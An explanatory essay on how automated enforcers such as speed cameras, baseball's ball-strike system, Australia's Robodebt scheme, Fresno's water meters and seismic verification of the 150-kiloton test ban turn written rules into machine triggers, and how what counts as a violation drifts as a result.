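# Automated enforcement mechanisms and the drift of what counts as a violation

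## The parts of an automated enforcer and how its idea of a violation can change

An automated enforcer is a system that imposes a consequence when a set condition is met, without a human deciding each case. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when their coded conditions are met, do the same without needing police to enforce them. Related systems include circuit breakers, which halt stock trading after a steep fall in prices, monitoring networks that detect banned nuclear tests, and the Soviet system Perimeter, which was designed so that a nuclear counterstrike could be launched even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

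An automated enforcer responds when its trigger is met. The trigger is the exact condition the system tests, and it is never quite the same as the rule. To enforce a rule against driving faster than 30 miles an hour on a certain street, for example, the machine compares a number from an instrument with a number in its settings. For most practical purposes, the acts that meet the trigger are the violations, so a change in the trigger changes which acts are violations, even if the law stays the same. Drift is a change over time in what counts as a violation, whether or not the written rule changes.

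### A speed camera, part by part

The written rule on a British road is the posted limit, which police enforce regardless of how the authorities arrived at it. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, which Hatton (2025) wrote for the National Police Chiefs' Council, gives the rule's aim as preventing harm and saving lives. No instrument can measure a crash that hasn't happened, so the law uses speed as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is about. Some limits serve other aims, such as smoothing motorway traffic or improving air quality.

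The sensor is the camera with its radar, laser or road loops. Every sensor has a detection limit, a size below which it cannot reliably detect or identify an event. This limit hardly matters for a car, but it matters a great deal for a small underground explosion. Sensors also make errors. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, must approve each type of speed device, and an approved device may read high by at most 2 mph, or 3% at speeds above 66 mph.

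A raw reading is rarely the quantity in the rule, so the enforcer needs a conversion rule, a formula or procedure that calculates that quantity from the reading. For example, average-speed cameras photograph a car at two points, and the system divides the distance between the points by the time between the photographs. If the points are recorded as a mile apart and the car takes 100 seconds, the formula gives 36 mph. But if the surveyor made a mistake and the distance is really 0.97 miles, the car was doing just under 35 mph. If action starts at 35 mph, the driver receives a speeding letter only because of the surveyor's mistake.

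The threshold is the value at which a reading meets the trigger. In Hatton's table it is the speed limit plus 10% plus 2 mph, which gives 35 mph for a 30 mph limit, 46 for a 40 and 79 for a 70. Any speed over the limit is still an offence, and police may prosecute below the threshold case by case. But Hatton concedes that publishing the figures has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers have worked out that they can expect no trouble below the threshold.

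The response to speeding ranges from words of advice through a speed awareness course and a fixed penalty (a fine and three points on the licence) to a court summons, which starts at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone. An officer at the roadside can take the surroundings into account when choosing. Hatton suggests that a small excess near a school at certain times of day might justify a summons, while a similar offence outside term might merit only advice. Cameras detect a significant majority of speeding offences and take no account of mitigating factors. Camera enforcement is not fully automated, though, because police process the cases afterwards and do not act on every activation.

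An override is a power to stop, reverse or suspend the automatic response. England used one in 2025. Some of its motorways vary their speed limits through the day on electronic signs, and the cameras must match the signs. In December the transport minister Simon Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, told Parliament that a slight delay between the two had caught drivers who had no time to react to a new limit, or whose limit had already changed. This had happened about 2,650 times since 2021. His department learned of the problem after someone challenged a speeding charge. On 17 October National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, had told its supplier to pause sending data to the police. The police chiefs then had forces cancel pending prosecutions whether or not the fault had affected them. This was a blunt remedy, because tens of thousands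 of drivers escaped speed awareness courses so that police could undo at most a few thousand errors.

The last part is revision of the rule, which covers who may change the limit, the threshold or the equipment, and how. For the camera, governments and local authorities set limits, each chief constable sets enforcement policy, and the road operator and its supplier upgrade the hardware. The motorway fault began with an upgrade, which attracts the least public attention of these three kinds of change.

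### Tripwires, and what happens when a part breaks

A tripwire is a condition that, when met, raises an alarm or halts activity without itself imposing a penalty. A roadside sign that flashes drivers' speeds is a tripwire, but the same radar becomes part of an enforcer if it is connected to the office that issues fines. Market circuit breakers are also tripwires, because they stop trading and fine no one. A false alarm, in which the condition is met although no real violation or attack occurred, usually does less harm with a tripwire than with an enforcer, though halting a market still does some harm.

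Designers also have to decide what happens when a component fails or a signal stops arriving. A system that fails safe defaults to the harmless outcome, so a camera without power sends no fines. What counts as safe depends on whose safety is considered, since a dead camera is safer for drivers than for pedestrians. In a system that fails deadly, the loss of a signal counts towards triggering the response. Perimeter leaned towards this design because a successful attack might destroy the people and cables that would have reported it. Neither design helps when a part keeps running but gives wrong answers, as the motorway cameras did for four years.

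### Four routes of drift

What counts as a violation changes most visibly when the police openly revise the threshold. Auto Express' *UK speed camera tolerances* reports that London's Metropolitan Police cut their margin from 10% plus 3 mph to 10% plus 2 mph. In a 30 mph zone, that lowers the trigger from 36 mph to 35, so a commuter who drove at 35 every morning became an offender even though neither the law nor their driving had changed. The force says it may vary the figure at any time. New Zealand Police removed their threshold guidance altogether in May 2021, and one of their draft memos noted that some motorists had taken earlier camera settings for an informal tolerance. By contrast, the Police Service of Northern Ireland, PSNI (2025), refused a request to disclose its camera thresholds, so drivers there know the speed limit but can't tell whether the trigger has moved.

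The measurement can also change while the written rule stays the same. On the motorways, every written limit kept its legal meaning, but the cameras recorded some lawful driving as speeding. A faulty camera, unlike an officer who misjudges one car, repeats its mistake until somebody notices, and this fault took a long time to come out. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes the independent review, which found that National Highways first heard of an issue in January 2025, eleven months before the public did, and put the number of suspect cameras at 154, across 22 police areas. Testing then found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, reported that the Home Office revoked the cameras' approval, which in effect made them unusable for catching speeders. A smaller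 installation in Ireland went wrong on a similar scale. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that defects in just two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences.

The interpretation of a rule can also change. British law exempts vehicles from speed limits when they are used for fire, ambulance or police purposes and the limit would hinder that use. In November 2021 a court ruled that the exemption does not cover "blood bikes", the volunteer motorcycles that carry blood to hospitals, as Hatton's guidance records. Anyone who had relied on a broader reading could no longer do so, although Parliament had not changed the wording and no one had adjusted a camera.

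The fourth route is a change in circumstances while a numerical threshold stays fixed, which requires nobody to do anything. In 1972 the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and that figure stayed the same for the next fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold. The sum would have bought two new cars in 1972 but only a used one by the 2020s. As a result, a good deal of ordinary business could meet a threshold that had once singled out unusual transactions.

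### Why people automate enforcement

The obvious reason to automate enforcement is volume. The affected motorway cameras alone recorded about 6 million activations in four years, and no police force could make that many roadside stops. Machines also treat similar cases the same way, and they can respond when events move too fast for a committee, as in a market crash.

A subtler reason comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Some threats would hurt both sides if carried out, such as an expensive strike over a few cents of pay. Such a threat is useful for deterring the other side, but once they have gone ahead anyway, carrying it out brings its maker only loss. An opponent who foresees this has no reason to believe the threat. It becomes credible only if its maker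 can arrange, visibly and in advance, to be unable to back out, and if the threat then works, nobody has to carry it out.

Schelling's examples include some simple automated enforcers. A time lock on a bank vault defeats a robber because the manager cannot open the door, however frightened he is. Police carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so a driver gained nothing by threatening an officer who had written down the licence number before speaking to him.

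Two requirements follow, and both favour machine-like triggers. The first is that carrying out a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment. Schelling wanted this because when the moment comes, both parties will prefer to find that the line has not quite been crossed. His example was the American agency running Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would reward countries with sound policies and penalise the others. It had fixed no base figures, so no one could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not believable. The second requirement is that the threat be tied to visible acts, even if its maker cares about something else, which makes commitment one source of proxies. A threat meant to prevent the use of weapons, for example, might punish carrying them. Promises work the same way, as when an employer who cannot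 observe effort pays commission on sales.

Schelling also saw its costs. Two parties who bind themselves to incompatible positions are stuck. A fixed line encourages an opponent to advance in steps too small to trigger the response, much as drivers settle at 34. Every visible loophole also weakens the commitment, including an override that protects people from a broken machine, because it shows them that the machine can be stopped. The British government faced this problem when it paused the motorway data in October 2025. It said nothing in public until December, and Lightwood explained that an earlier announcement risked changing how people drove. For two months, drivers were deterred partly by an enforcer they didn't know had been switched off.

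### Why triggers are hard to write

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. "No driving above 55 miles per hour" is a rule because the limit is set in advance, while "no driving at an excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides later what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, since someone has to decide in advance what is allowed, but standards take more work to apply, since someone has to decide it for every case. When the same conduct occurs millions of times, a rule tends to take less work overall.

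A conventional automated enforcer can only apply a rule whose content is set before the act, so anyone who builds one to enforce a standard must first turn the standard into a rule. The resulting rule can be both overinclusive and underinclusive. A 30 mph limit catches the driver doing 36 on an empty road at three in the morning and misses the one doing 29 past a school gate in snow. Kaplow distinguished the difference between rules and standards from complexity. A limit that drops in rain and at school hours is still a rule, and a machine can apply it, but someone has to anticipate those conditions. Even a simple limit leaves choices open. When researchers asked programmers to code a speed limit, their programs issued widely different numbers of tickets for the same drive.

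The other difficulty is the wording of rules. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general term has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, which the word alone does not settle. He later called this "open texture", an idea that Bix (1991) traces back to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. More careful drafting helps only with the doubtful cases that drafters can foresee, not with those raised by later inventions.

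The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core was not secure. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as holding that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself. That is a strong claim, but a machine faces a problem even if the claim is wrong. A park gate that stops anything with an engine would settle the cases on Hart's list, letting bicycles, skates and toy cars pass and stopping the aeroplane. It would also stop the memorial truck and the ambulance, because no one built the rule's purpose into it. When electric scooters arrive, the park has to decide whether a motor is an engine. The uncertainty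 has moved from the word "vehicle" to the gate's specification, where fewer people will see how someone resolves it.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Even a well-written trigger can produce mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose ten of a million events are real violations, and a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

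In general, if a fraction *p* of events are violations, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of the violations and a fraction *f* of everything else, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can make most alarms false. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-flag rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%. If the million instead included 100,000 violations, the same detector would raise 900 false alarms and 100,000 real ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

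Speeding is common, which partly explains why the known motorway errors made up only about 0.04% of activations, or fewer than two a day, according to National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). That percentage is a share of alarms, not of innocent drivers. Surprise nuclear attacks are so rare that even a detector with an excellent error rate could be wrong nearly every time it raised an alarm.

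The usual remedy is to have a second detector check each alarm. If it has the same 0.1% error rate and the two detectors err independently, the thousand false alarms shrink to about one. Two cameras with the same faulty upgrade do not err independently.

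## Turning a written rule into a machine test

A speed limit seems easy to automate because a program only has to compare the recorded speed with the limit. In 2013, law professor Woodrow Hartzog and three teachers at the US military academy at West Point, Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, tested how much room that comparison leaves for interpretation. For their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, they had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits for the same drive.

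### One drive and 52 programs

The on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius recorded the speeds during a journey of about an hour. The researchers made a second file by hand, with realistic speed limits for the route. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), and they had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and also explained it aloud.

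The programmers worked independently, and their programs issued widely different numbers of tickets. Some issued none, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics.

Even when a car's speed is not in doubt, a speed limit does not specify how to count offences, because its drafters had in mind a police officer with a radar gun, who takes a reading or two of each car and writes at most one ticket. A sensor inside the car takes readings for the whole journey, so the programmer has to decide whether each reading over the limit is a separate offence or a run of them counts as one, and whether a longer run is a worse offence.

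A hypothetical drive shows how much depends on the way a speed limit is turned into a machine test. A car spends ten minutes in a 30 mph zone while a sensor records its speed once a second. In each minute, the car travels at 31 mph for 40 seconds and 29 mph for the other 20.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 30 mph | 400 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 30 mph | 10 |
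| Each stretch above 30 mph, joining stretches less than a minute apart | 1 |
| Each stretch above 35 mph, to allow a margin | 0 |

A programmer could defend any of the four as a reading of "no driving above 30", but under the first, the number of offences depends on the sensor's sampling rate, which no legislature has voted on. If the next model of sensor takes ten readings a second, the same drive would produce 4,000 tickets.

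The margin in the last row, unlike the other choices, determines how much of the law to enforce. Ars Technica reports that some students who had coded the letter of the law found that their programs wrote far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers let drivers go 5 or 10 mph over. One argument for some margin is that the Prius ran over the limit on hilly stretches even with the cruise control set exactly at it, so a driver who was trying to obey the law still broke it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) note in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that builders of red-light cameras, who face a similar choice, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. They also point out that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that the police would be lenient. If a council posts a limit of 30 because it expects officers to act at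 36, a camera that acts at 31 enforces a stricter limit than the council intended.

Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by the programs they had just written. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on Hartzog and Conti's presentation of the work, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

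The spread may overstate how much the programs disagreed, because it depends only on the two most extreme results and would be the same if the other 50 of the 52 programs had agreed. The programmers were also students with no legal training, and they didn't have to deal with complaints from motorists. A police force that bought the one-ticket-per-reading program would notice the problem within a day. It would take much longer to notice that its supplier had picked the second row of the table when the council would have picked the third, because ten tickets for ten minutes of mild speeding looks plausible. The paper warns against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, since apparently minor details need a decision by somebody with the authority to make rules, and it calls for the code to be open to inspection. The legal scholar Harry Surden, who moderated the session, observed that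 outside companies were already coding the law in taxation. The makers of TurboTax, a popular American program for filling in tax returns, have made many judgments about tax law that the tax authority accepts more or less without question.

### Adding a lawyer

The natural remedy is to have a lawyer work with the programmer, which Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tried in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool that lets ordinary people enter their circumstances and learn how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

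Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice, even when the team included the law student. The participants did not notice, and the computer scientists in particular were confident in their tools. Escher and colleagues, who had more than 100 hours of recordings, attributed much of the problem to training. Computer scientists learn to reason only within a closed set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh a text against its purpose and circumstances. The mixed pairs had no method for moving between the two ways of thinking.

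The tools' errors typically made the law out to be stricter than it is, which matters more than how many errors there were. Random errors would hurt some people and help others, but consistently harsh ones amount to a new, tougher law that nobody passed. The work of fifteen student teams on one statute cannot establish that legal software is generally too strict, but systems in actual use have contained similar inventions. Colorado's welfare benefits software asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law or in the state's administrative guidance.

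Having legislators write in something closer to code would not be enough either. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on law and computation, collects numerical provisions in European traffic law that have strange consequences when someone works through the arithmetic. It finds that drafters could have missed some of these problems even if they had written the provisions in pseudocode, which is partway between English and a programming language.

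### Seven years of looking for the strike zone

The students had two weeks, and the bankruptcy teams had much less. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, spent seven years on a single rule. It had money, excellent data and minor leagues where it could experiment.

In baseball, when a pitcher throws the ball and the batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a slab in the ground called home plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. A pitch that misses it is a "ball", and four balls give the batter a free walk to first base. The rulebook defines the box by the batter's body, so on paper this is a question of geometry. The Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS, tracks the pitch with twelve high-speed cameras and calculates whether it passed through the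 zone.

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces how the league arrived at the strike zone that the machine now applies. That zone has a different top, bottom and shape from the rulebook's.

| Feature | Rulebook | Versions MLB tried, ending with the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | Based on height (2019); 56% of height (2021); 51% (2022); based on stance (2023); 53.5% of height (2024) |
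| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | Based on height (2019); 28% of height (2021); 27% (2022); based on stance (2023); 27% of height (2024) |
| Width | Width of home plate | 17 inches (2019); 19 (2020); 17 (2023) |
| Shape | Solid box over the plate | Solid box (2019); flat plane, tried at the front of the plate and 10 inches from its back tip (2021); flat plane at the middle of the plate (2023) |
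| Who decides | The umpire, with no appeal | Machine on every pitch (2019); both formats on trial (2022); umpire, with appeals to the machine (2024) |

The league switched from stance to height because of the limits of its tracking equipment. Under the rulebook, a batter who crouches has a smaller zone. In 2023 the league tried to reproduce this by setting the bottom of the zone at the bend of the back knee and the top eight inches above the middle of the hips. But the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and league officials worried about the reliability of the data. They went back to setting both limits as a share of the batter's standing height without shoes. Two six-foot batters now have the same zone, from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground, however differently they stand.

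The league chose the percentages with its audience in mind. Fans like to see batters hit the ball, so officials watched how each setting affected strikeouts and walks. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks by an offsetting amount, and the league found it hard to get more balls into play. Neither reliability nor human anatomy made 53.5% a better choice than 53% or 54%. The final setting produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing and a zone a little smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

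The league adopted the flat plane after a dispute over curveballs, which drop steeply as they reach the batter. Under the rulebook, a curveball is a strike if it clips any part of the box, even the front edge at knee height, but umpires hardly ever call that pitch a strike. The first version of ABS followed the rulebook, and players found the zone "uncomfortable". The league therefore changed the test to match umpires' habits rather than the written rule. It flattened the box into a plane, then moved the plane back eight and a half inches, from the front of the plate to the middle. A pitch falling at ten degrees drops another inch and a half over that distance, enough to take many of the disputed curveballs below the zone. The league's head of umpire operations told Wang and colleagues that the league had asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, and had considered their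 answers when placing the plane.

League officials have put the system's median error at 0.17 inches. Lowering the top of the zone from 56% of a batter's height to 51% moved it 3.6 inches for a six-foot batter, about twenty times as much. Better cameras would not settle where the top of the zone should be. The definition of the zone also affects measures of umpires' accuracy. Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades every umpire, put their accuracy in 2025 at between 91% and 96%, but the league's public pitch data use a flat zone instead of the rulebook's solid one. Some of the calls counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct under the written rule.

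The league also had to decide how often to use the machine. Under the challenge format, the umpire calls every pitch, and a team that disagrees can appeal to ABS, whose call is final. A team can keep challenging until it has lost two challenges in a game. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this format, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to call every pitch. Fans split 47%, 30% and 23% on the same options. A large majority of both groups therefore wanted a person to make the first call. Some umpires, though, apparently preferred full automation to having their calls challenged in front of the crowd.

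One reason for the preference is framing, in which the catcher shifts his body and glove as he receives a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. An outsider may call this cheating, but many people in baseball call it an art. Framing would be useless if the machine called every pitch, but it still helps under the challenge format. In the top minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, on roughly 1% of pitches, so umpires still decided almost every call. A pitch can miss the machine's zone and remain a strike because nobody appealed, or because the team had already used up its two failed challenges. MLB adopted this arrangement for every regular-season game in 2026.

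The reasons given here come mostly from the league itself. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven of its executives and eleven fans but no current players or umpires, and the executives may remember the process as more orderly than it was. The sequence of versions is harder to present as orderly. For all five features in the table, the league reversed a decision or abandoned its first idea, while the rulebook definition stayed as it had been since 1996.

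### Robodebt

Baseball's experiments led to a few extra strikeouts for some minor-league batters. The Australian government applied a much worse conversion rule to its poorest citizens and kept using it after they complained. Between 2015 and 2019, it used a data-matching scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare and make them repay the money.

In Australia, a person's entitlement to unemployment benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed annual earnings, so the scheme calculated fortnightly earnings by spreading the year's total evenly over the fortnights.

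Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to A$500 in each fortnight out of work and received exactly that. But on an income of A$1,000 the benefit would be

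500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The system calculates that the government overpaid by A$450 thirteen times and issues a demand for A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also lowers the person's calculated income by A$1,000 in each fortnight of work, but this does not help them because they were not claiming anything then.

The annual total and the division are both correct, and averaging gives the right benefit for someone whose pay never varies. It goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are a large share of those who need benefits, and the error can also be at the government's expense. Under the same made-up formula, a person who claims all year and alternates between earning nothing and earning A$200 should lose A$50 every second fortnight. Their average is A$100, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so averaging would miss a real overpayment. The timing of income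 would stop mattering only if everyone claimed all year and each extra dollar reduced the benefit by the same amount. This benefit doesn't work that way, because income within the tax-free allowance doesn't reduce it and it can't fall below zero.

Officials had used averages before, but they had usually checked a mismatch first, for instance by getting pay records from the employer. Robodebt passed that work to the recipient, who received a letter and had to account for earnings that might be several years old. If the person did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system used the average.

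When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with the legislation, and that the cabinet approved the scheme without being told.

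That last finding makes it hard to call Robodebt a programming error. Studies cited by Escher and colleagues attribute its haphazard design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and cut spending. They also find that the developers could have built in standards that lawyers and state officials had presented to them, but chose a cheaper design. The bankruptcy teams overstated the law because they misunderstood it, whereas the Australian government had people who understood the law well enough but also had a financial incentive to reject their reading.

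### Whether the machine is the rule

Wang and colleagues argue from their history that the technology "itself constitutes what the rule is", whereas people usually treat an enforcement system as an approximation to a rule. They illustrate this with an old joke about three umpires. The first says that he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says that he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em." On this view ABS is the third umpire, and anyone evaluating it should look at how people experience the system as well as how closely it matches the written rule.

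The league did not design the final version of the automated ball-strike system (ABS) to match the rulebook as closely as possible, so its distance from the rulebook is a poor measure of its success. Fans praise the system for getting calls right even though its strike zone differs from the rulebook's. British drivers who settle at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone have likewise learned the camera's threshold rather than the legal limit. Wang and colleagues extend the point to social media, where users test what a moderation filter will remove, regardless of the published policy.

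Robodebt is hard to reconcile with the view that the enforcement software is the rule. If it were, 433,000 people would have owed the money the software calculated. The court could call those debts unlawful only because the statute required something that the software did not calculate. Similarly, we can call the motorway cameras in England faulty only because we have some idea of a speeding offence that does not come from the cameras.

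H. L. A. Hart had an answer to the third umpire in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a scorer's ruling can be final without being infallible, because the scorer is still trying to apply a scoring rule and can get it wrong even if nobody can correct the result. A game in which the score was whatever the scorer said would be a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The distinction fits ABS quite well. Its verdict on a challenge is final, but if a camera slipped and the zone moved four inches to the left, spectators would say that the machine was wrong.

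They would be comparing it with the zone the league had chosen, though, not the one in the rulebook. The baseball and Australian cases seem to differ here. MLB writes the rulebook and also approved the machine's settings, so when the two differ, one can fairly argue that the settings are the newer rule. In Australia, parliament wrote the statute and a department built the test. The department had no power to amend the statute by dividing by 26, and its software's output was only a claim about what people owed. For about four years, that distinction did very little to help people who were being pursued by debt collectors. Wang and colleagues are right about what such people live under, but they go too far if they mean that a court has nothing left to find.

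People's experience of these systems can reveal that a rule has become intolerable, but it is a poor way to detect measurement errors. Fans told Wang and colleagues that ABS was "99% accurate", and cited the ten-second animation that the stadium screen shows after each challenge, in which the ball passes the edge of the zone. The league has published few figures on the system's error, and the animation would look just as convincing if the zone were in the wrong place.

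### Fresno's lawns

A system can also measure accurately, enforce a lawful rule as written, and still fail. Fresno, a city in a dry part of California, has allowed residents to water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer since the mid-1990s. In 2016 its five part-time inspectors issued 3,113 fines. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, reports that 68% of households broke the rule at least once that summer and that the city punished 0.4% of violations. He suggests that this "optimal hypocrisy", as he calls it, may suit politicians, because a strict law pleases the activists who asked for it, while lax enforcement, which is harder to see, spares the larger number of voters who would dislike obeying it.

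Smart water meters let a city catch nearly everyone who waters at a forbidden hour. A meter records how much water a house uses and when, but not where the water goes, so the city has to treat heavy use at those hours as watering. In *Man vs. Machine* (2023), Oliver Browne, Ludovica Gazze, Michael Greenstone and Olga Rostapshova report a field experiment that randomly assigned households to automated enforcement with these meters or to the usual inspectors, and also varied the size of the fines. Automation raised the share of households that the city punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, while larger fines made little difference. By the usual standards of environmental policy, automation was an inexpensive success.

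Complaints to the city, however, rose roughly twelvefold, and the city cancelled automated enforcement. Wang and colleagues' view fits Fresno better than it fit Australia. The written rule had allowed watering three nights a week for two decades and had not changed, so residents lost no right on paper. But the rule in practice had let most of them water when they liked, and enforcement by meter ended that.

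## The 150-kiloton nuclear test limit and the formula that decided compliance

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1970s and 1980s centered on a correction of a few tenths in the formula that American analysts used to convert seismic readings into explosive energy. The treaty limit stayed at 150 kilotons throughout, but the same explosion could look like a gross violation or a lawful test depending on the size of that correction.

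### The limit and its parts

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It bans the two countries from testing nuclear weapons underground with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismology had little influence on the choice, since stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

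The treaty took effect in 1976. The US Senate did not consent to it until 1990, but both governments said in the meantime that they were keeping to the limit. The treaty had a threshold, sensors and a conversion rule, and a high reading worked much like a tripwire, setting off a diplomatic protest. It was not an automated enforcer, because no penalty followed automatically from a breach. Under what became known as the "whoops" clause, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

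Seismic stations all over the world pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, so the detection limit hardly mattered. The hard part was working out how big an explosion had been.

### From ground motion to kilotons

Analysts relied mainly on the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and reaches a station first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by a research office of the US Congress, explains the two steps. The first turns the recorded wave into a magnitude:

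*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *c*

Here *A* is the height of the wave in nanometres, *T* is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and *c* corrects for the distance to the station. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit of magnitude. After averaging many stations, analysts relate the magnitude to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + bias correction

Seismologists find the constants *a* and *b* in the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, which relates magnitude to yield in kilotons, from explosions whose yields they already know. The Americans used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government classified the values it used, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a version for large Nevada explosions, log *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95, which is the same as *m* = 3.96 + 0.8 log *Y*. By that formula,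 a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.70.

Nevada lies in a geologically young, active region where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and absorbs much less. Distant stations therefore record a larger wave from a bomb in Kazakhstan than from an identical one in Nevada. This difference in magnitude is the site bias, which the bias correction is supposed to remove.

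Suppose the bias is 0.35 units. A lawful 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan then has a magnitude of 6.05 instead of 5.70. An analyst who puts 6.05 into the Nevada formula gets

log *Y* = 1.25 × 6.05 − 4.95 = 2.61, so *Y* is about 410 kilotons.

Even if every seismometer works perfectly, an uncorrected bias multiplies the estimated yield by 10 to the power of (bias ÷ *b*). With *b* at 0.8, the factor here is about 2.7. If *b* were 0.75, it would be 2.9, and the same test would be estimated at about 440 kilotons.

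The United States had already seen the Nevada formula overestimate a yield on its own territory. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

### The correction of 1977

Soon after the treaty took effect, the US Air Force unit that ran the seismic network began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, however, the panel recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the government's figure as 0.2, although the evidence presented at the time pointed to at least 0.40 for the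 Kazakh site.

The table shows the effect of such a choice, using their Nevada formula to calculate how large a test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear.

| Correction applied | If the true bias is 0.35 | If the true bias is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 kt | 550 kt |
| 0.20 | 230 kt | 310 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

The panel's caution had a drawback, since a low correction catches more cheating but also makes more lawful tests look illegal. A correction that is too high makes illegal tests look lawful. If analysts subtracted 0.45 when the true bias was 0.35, a 200-kiloton test would appear to be 150 kilotons.

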